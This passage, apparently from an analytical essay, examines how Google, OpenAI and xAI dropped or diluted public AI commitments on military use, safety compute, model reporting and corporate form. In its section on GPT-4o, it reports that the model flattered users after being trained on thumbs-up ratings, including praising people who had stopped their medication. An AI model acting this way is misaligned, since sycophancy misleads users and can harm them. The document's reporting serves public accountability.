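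At first Google seemed willing to give up business to keep its promise. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also admitted that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway. By 2021 it was less wary and signed up to Project Nimbus, which provides advanced AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for cloud work worth up to $9 billion.

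On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue. In *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck (2025) used an archived copy to show that the list was still online on January 30. Demis Hassabis and a colleague gave the company's reasons in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*: AI had become a general-purpose technology, there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", and democracies should lead. Google would now judge whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Hassabis and his colleague didn't mention weapons or surveillance.

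Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, pointed out the contradiction to colleagues and describes it in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

### What Google sold the military afterwards

Five months after the deletion, Google signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers in which the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform for all its personnel that ran on Google's Gemini, and in March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified work (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). On April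 28 Google confirmed a deal for classified work, covering "any lawful government purpose" (The Next Web).

In 2018 Google promised not to build certain technologies, but its 2026 classified contract with the Pentagon only covers how the customer should use Gemini. Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, also thinks Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped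 the government from doing something lawful.

The $200 million contract can't explain much by itself. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $350 billion in 2024, so $200 million was roughly five hours' revenue. Google had more reason to fear leaving a large and growing market to its competitors. Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) that eight companies had agreements covering classified networks by May 1, 2026. DW noted that Anthropic, still in its dispute with the Pentagon, was not among them.

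Anthropic's treatment gave Google another reason to sign, since refusing could now bring penalties. But it can't explain the deletion in February 2025, because the Pentagon didn't demand "any lawful use" from its suppliers until January 2026. Nobody is known to have forced Google to make the change. Google cited competition between countries. That explanation may have been sincere, but the change also opened up business that competitors were already pursuing, so a commercial motive is likely, even if it wasn't the only one.

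It is less clear whether the deletion changed what Google sold. Google did military work while the promise was in force, and it could have argued that Gemini, a general-purpose model, didn't have injury as its principal purpose. Google also turned down at least one weapons project after deleting the promise. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, despite a successful entry. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). So Google still seemed reluctant to build a particular weapon, which is close to what it had promised in 2018.

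Under the old principles, employees could point to a written rule and ask whether a project broke it. Without that rule, Turner had to start from scratch, and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee the military's use of the models. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied.

### Why the protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand. Fewer people signed than in 2018, although Google had roughly doubled in size since then. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees once used to organise. Some employees didn't know about the deal because Google hadn't announced it internally.

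This suggests that Google also had a commercial reason to make the original promise. In 2018 it risked losing engineers it badly needed, and a promise about weapons helped keep them. Once the threat of a walkout weakened, the company had less commercial reason to keep the promise. The executives who wrote it may have meant it, but they gave no outsider the power to enforce it.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the sale agreement barred military and intelligence uses of its technology, according to Hassabis. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the classified deal broke that pledge. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run a weapon such as a drone. So the pledge may not have been broken yet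 in the strictest sense, but Google has given up the power to prevent a breach.

Turner believed that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a signatory of the 2018 pledge, could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. He guesses that Dean never made the threat, but he has no direct evidence of what Dean told management. Dean left in August. In an update to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a longer version of his account, Turner acknowledges that no public information links Dean's exit to the Pentagon, though Fortune (2026) reported that a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" was among the things troubling DeepMind's staff.

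### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI had a broader rule than Google and removed it sooner. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version still prohibited using OpenAI's service to develop or use weapons, but no longer prohibited military use in general. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change two days later.

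OpenAI first said that it had rewritten the page to make it "clearer" and "more readable". That explains the new layout but not the removal of the words "military and warfare", which were already clear. In a later email, a spokesperson explained that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new policy would give it "the ability to have these discussions".

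So OpenAI came close to saying that the ban blocked work it wanted to do. It may not have wanted that work for the money, since better cybersecurity is a public good and research grants are small. But the new rule also allowed far more than cybersecurity. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve defences against drones, and in 2025 it got its own $200 million Pentagon contract.

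The ban may have restrained OpenAI very little while it lasted. In 2023 the company wouldn't tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the rule, and US military staff seem to have already been using ChatGPT for paperwork.

Commercial pressure also pushed OpenAI the other way. After it accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified networks in early 2026, some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Two experts told Nolan that Google's later contract appeared to be weaker, but it caused much less public outrage. Customers can punish a company for dropping a principle, but whether they do seems to depend a good deal on how much press coverage the company gets.

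### xAI stops being a benefit corporation

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the legal form that Anthropic uses in Delaware. By law, its purposes included a "material positive impact on society and the environment". By May 9, 2024, xAI had given up its benefit corporation status. The public didn't find out until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

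The timing was embarrassing because Musk was then suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. xAI gave no public explanation for the change. It announced a $6 billion funding round later that May, but there is no public evidence that investors demanded the change, and Anthropic has raised far more as a public benefit corporation. xAI may have wanted fewer obligations.

Public benefit corporation status probably hadn't constrained xAI much, for the same reasons Delaware's version hardly constrains Anthropic's directors. Dropping it shows more about how little the company valued the commitment than about any particular decision it made afterwards.

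### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was the company's most expensive promise to safety research, and it didn't delete it.

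The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the group into its other research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised (Kahn, 2024). It got a much smaller share of the normal budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, as reported by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

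Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads it. Nobody told the team whether it would get 5% a year for four years, or very little for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. The promise was also for work on controlling superintelligence, to which OpenAI had written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so the Superalignment team wasn't necessarily entitled to everything promised. In 2024 OpenAI told US senators that the commitment covered a "multi-year period". On the most generous reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep it.

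The wording also made the promise easier to keep later. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, and so owed the research 20. If it has 5,000 units in 2027, it could provide those 20 by giving up 0.4% of its capacity. But that wouldn't replace what researchers could have learned in 2023 and 2024, when chips were scarce and keeping the promise would have taken a larger share of OpenAI's capacity.

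OpenAI also couldn't easily count its other safety work towards the total, because it had described the new team's research as additional to its work on current models such as ChatGPT. But after Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company would concentrate on testing the models it was developing.

The evidence of commercial pressure here is fairly good. Any chip the team used was unavailable for products or for training OpenAI's next model, and Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Office politics may have contributed too. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that. Another said it had been there from the start, in which case the board crisis can't be the whole explanation. Kahn's sources were all anonymous and OpenAI didn't answer his questions, but Leike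 made much the same complaint under his own name.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free. The company didn't publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, until April 16. The card was six pages long and gave little detail about tests for dangerous capabilities.

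In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on "all new significant model public releases". At the Seoul summit in 2024 it promised "public transparency" about how it assessed and managed severe risks, except where disclosure would increase the danger or reveal sensitive commercial information. Neither promise included a deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

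Google explained the delay by saying that the March version was "experimental" and that it published model cards when a product became generally available. It also said it had already tested the model for safety. However, people using Gemini in March faced the same risks whatever Google called the release, and the White House promise made no exception for experiments.

If Google had finished its tests before the launch, it could have published a summary the same day for very little money. Delaying the launch until the document was ready would have been a bigger disadvantage, because OpenAI and others were releasing new models every few weeks. In February, Sergey Brin had told the Gemini team that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". Haste is therefore a plausible cause of the gap, but ordinary disorganisation would have produced it too. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report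 at all because, it said, the model wasn't a frontier model.

The delay stopped outside experts from examining Google's reasoning before millions of people had access to Gemini, though it may not have made the model more dangerous. California has since required developers to issue a report when they release a model covered by SB 53, so a company that calls a public launch an experiment may now have to defend that description to the attorney general.

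### How a flattering ChatGPT passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, included a rule against this: "Don't be sycophantic". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

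OpenAI explained in two blog posts what had happened. It trains models by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well, and for this update it had added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Because people often like to hear that they are right, the new score weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

Giving more weight to users' approval can lead a model to flatter people, even if nobody decides that it should. Suppose, in an invented example, that someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts half as much as quality, the honest answer scores higher, 11 to 10.5. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 15 to 14.

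Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the launch that the model seemed slightly off. But the company's release process had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it and later called this "the wrong call".

Clicks aren't revenue, and OpenAI has said that it doesn't want people to use ChatGPT for its own sake. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that users of this version had also been more likely to come back each day, and a company that sells subscriptions has an obvious interest in that. It is still hard to separate commercial pressure from an honest mistake, since approval is also a reasonable sign that a product is helping people. The case does show that OpenAI gave more weight to numbers about users than to testers' doubts when the two conflicted.

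OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy and would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to let testers' judgment stop a release even when the metrics looked good. But the commercial pressure continued. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more restrained GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

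### Which failures could outsiders detect?

| Promise | How it failed | When the company departed from it | When the public found out | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Removed | February 4, 2025 | The same day | A public web page |
| OpenAI: no "military and warfare" use | Removed | January 10, 2024 | Two days later | A public web page |
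| xAI: benefit corporation status | Removed | By May 9, 2024 | August 2025 | State company records |
| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power | Apparently left unfunded | From 2023, by insiders' accounts | May 2024 | Resignations and anonymous sources |
| Google: reports on new models | Delayed | March 25, 2025 | The same day | A model without a model card |
| OpenAI: "Don't be sycophantic" | Outweighed by users' approval | April 2025 | Within days | Users' own conversations |

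A deleted promise is easy to detect if somebody keeps a copy of the old page. A missing document is also easy to notice, but only if people expect it on a certain day. xAI's change went unnoticed for 15 months even though the records were public, presumably because hardly anyone thought to check them.

Outsiders couldn't check the 20% promise because they didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or how much it gave to the research, and departing staff risked losing valuable shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the rule about shares and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The promise would have been much easier to check if OpenAI had stated a yearly number of chip-hours and let an auditor count them.

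The public could see GPT-4o's flattery but not the decision behind it, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known that testers had raised doubts if the company hadn't said so. If the model had given slightly worse advice instead of ridiculous praise, the problem might never have attracted attention.

Military work is the hardest to follow. The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, and the public didn't see them until over a year after the companies signed the original deals. The documents show what the companies agreed to build but not how soldiers use it. On a classified network, Google's own engineers may be unable to find out whether the Pentagon is using Gemini in a way the company says it shouldn't.
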